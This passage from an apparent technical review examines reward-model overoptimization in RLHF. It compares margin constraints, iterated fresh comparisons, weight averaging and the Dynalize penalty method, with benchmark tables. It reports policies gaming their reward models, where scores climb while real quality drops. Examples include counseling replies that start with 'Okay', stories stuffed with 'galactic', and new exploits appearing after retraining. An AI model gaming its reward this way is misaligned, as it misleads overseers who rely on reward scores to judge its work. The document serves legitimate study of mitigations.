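| Reward model | Ordinary loss | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
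| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.587 | 0.611 |

They also tried a hinge loss, which drops to zero once a margin reaches a set size and so stops pushing it wider. It beat the ordinary loss in only 5 of 12 tests on new prompts or on answers from new models, so unlimited margins may not be the main problem in runs this short.

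Hong and colleagues used RLOO, not PPO, for the policy experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for five epochs against each of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models. Gold scores stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the constrained one.

In a larger test, they compared a constrained 8-billion-parameter reward model with the published Skywork model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for length, the policy trained against the constrained model won 9.0% of comparisons and the one trained against the Skywork model won 8.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Average answer length changed much more, falling from 2,180 to 1,337. Other differences in how the two teams trained their reward models could also have contributed to these results.

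On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, raising the constraint's $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on the hardest pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but reduced accuracy on the easiest from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

Training with the constraint still requires choosing a stopping point, because margins can grow without limit. The constraint might make the exact stopping point matter less, but the published training curves cover only one epoch, and Hong and colleagues do not report testing longer runs.

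### New comparisons instead of more passes

A developer can collect new comparisons between answers from the current policy instead of training the reward model for a second epoch on the same answers. The current policy may already have learned to exploit the reward model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model for five epochs and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

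The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, gold scores became negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high divergences if each policy started again from the original model. For most methods, the improvements shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

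Training the reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, this meant four times as many pairs and updates, so the benefit could come from more data as well as from newer answers. But training on only the latest round's pairs also improved greatly on the first round, with the same number of pairs, epochs and updates. This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters.

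Wolf and colleagues did not vary the number of epochs, so we can't tell whether five was too many. Their results show, however, that stopping policy training in time can still matter. When each policy continued from the previous round's policy instead of starting again, it recovered poorly from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. Collecting new comparisons therefore makes late stopping less harmful, particularly if the developer also resets the policy, but a badly overoptimized policy may be hard to repair.

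The same study tested weight averaging, which combines several reward models into one by averaging their weights. The best-known version is WARM (weight averaged reward models), from 2024. Unlike an ensemble, the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. Averaging is meant to preserve features that all the models learned and partly cancel errors specific to one model.

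According to Wolf and colleagues, WARM found that weight averaging worked better than an ensemble. In Wolf and colleagues' own experiments, however, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was little better than using the latest one. They point out that their models had trained on quite different answers, unlike those in WARM. They trained every model for five epochs, so their results do not show whether averaging makes the number of epochs less important. Even with averaging, the developer still has to decide when to stop training each model.

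### Penalties for newly discovered exploits

Retraining the reward model takes time, during which the policy can find new flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a faster method, Dynalize, which leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties while the policy trains.

Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers along with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor, and can add one penalty at a time to a list. A second language model checks every new answer against the list. The reward becomes

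$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply}).$$

The system drops a penalty when the policy no longer triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on clinical counseling and creative writing, using a 35-billion-parameter policy and a variant of GRPO. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, which other language models graded:

| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Average late in training |
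|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (scale of 1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (scale of 0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality fell. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story eventually included the word "galactic".

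The penalties reduced the effect of the policy's stopping point but did not eliminate it. In counseling, training past the best checkpoint lowered the score by 0.30 points without penalties and by 0.08 with them. In creative writing, the drop was 2.9 points without penalties and 1.3 with them. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize, but two other graders confirmed the counseling result.

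The researchers then tried to fix the counseling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with one reply that triggered no penalties and another that triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model.

The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When a policy trained against the new model, quality again rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. Most of the exploits Dynalize found this time were different from the earlier ones. So the retraining may have corrected the known flaws, but the policy exploited others that test accuracy did not reveal.

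This looks worse for retraining than the results of Wolf and colleagues, but the two experiments used different kinds of labels. In the iterated simulation, the gold model judged new answers directly. Baldo and colleagues chose preferred replies that scored in the old reward model's top quarter, so the new pairs could pass on any of its biases that the penalties had missed. The original data was based on psychologists' judgments, but no psychologist compared the replies in the new pairs. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once to patch known exploits, which was not enough. They did not test repeated rounds of fresh human comparisons.
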